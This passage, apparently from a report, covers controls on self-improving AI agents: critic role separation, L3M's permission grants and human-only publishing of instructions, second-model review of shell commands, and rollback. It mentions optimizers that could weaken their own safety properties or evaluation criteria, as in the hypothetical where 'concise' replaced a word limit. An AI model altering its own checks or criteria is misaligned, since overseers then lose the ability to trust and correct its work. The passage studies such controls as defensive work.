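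AgentDevel provides some evidence that separating roles helps. Its critic is shown what the agent did but not the agent's prompt or code. When Zhang also gave the critic the prompt and code, the pass rate on development cases rose from 78.5% to 83.5%, but the test score fell from 34.2% to 32.5%, and the rate of newly broken cases more than doubled.

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) build limits on agents into the software that runs them. Each agent has a grant that lists what it may read, write and run, and it can't extend its own grant. An agent may study the logs of agents it supervises and propose new shared instructions for them, but only a person can publish those instructions.

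L3M's code includes machine-checked proofs of some of its safety properties. The compiler rejects any edit that violates a proved property, but it might accept one that weakens the property itself. Eisenach and colleagues therefore argue that when agents try to improve the harness, someone other than the optimizer must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, under a separate grant. They haven't yet measured any improvement from agents working this way.

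In tests on 37 command-line tasks, having a second model review every shell command added about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens, with no clear effect on success. About 2.4% of the reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. In the same tests, limiting the agent to tools whose effects were reversible or bounded in advance reduced the share of tasks it solved within three attempts from 41.7% to 27.0%. These figures are for controls on an agent's actions, not on changes to its criteria. Such changes are much rarer than shell commands, so reviewing them should take less effort overall, though each one may need more thought.

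### When to roll back

PROCTOR responds to any fall in the training pass rate. The Critic examines the newly failed cases, and the Optimizer gets up to three attempts to repair them before the system restores the last good prompt. On a suite of 17 cases, one random failure lowers the pass rate by 6 points, so this rule will sometimes undo a good edit. Repeating the failed cases first would take fewer runs than a full retest, but it would favour the new version unless the agent also repeated the cases that had passed.

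A criterion is harder to roll back than a prompt, because the loop may have used it to accept other changes. Suppose the retailer discovers in week ten that "concise" replaced the word limit in week four. If the agent has since adopted a template that produces long summaries, restoring the limit would leave that template in place. The retailer would need to retrieve the saved versions from week four and retest each later change under the restored limit.

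L3M can return an agent to an earlier point in its log and restore files the agent changed with reversible tools, but it can't take back a web request or code the agent has already sent elsewhere. In Hamm and Zhang's experiment, the lost categories were not visible in the final prompt, so a check at the end of the run would have found nothing to undo. In a deployed system, people would already have used the worse versions.
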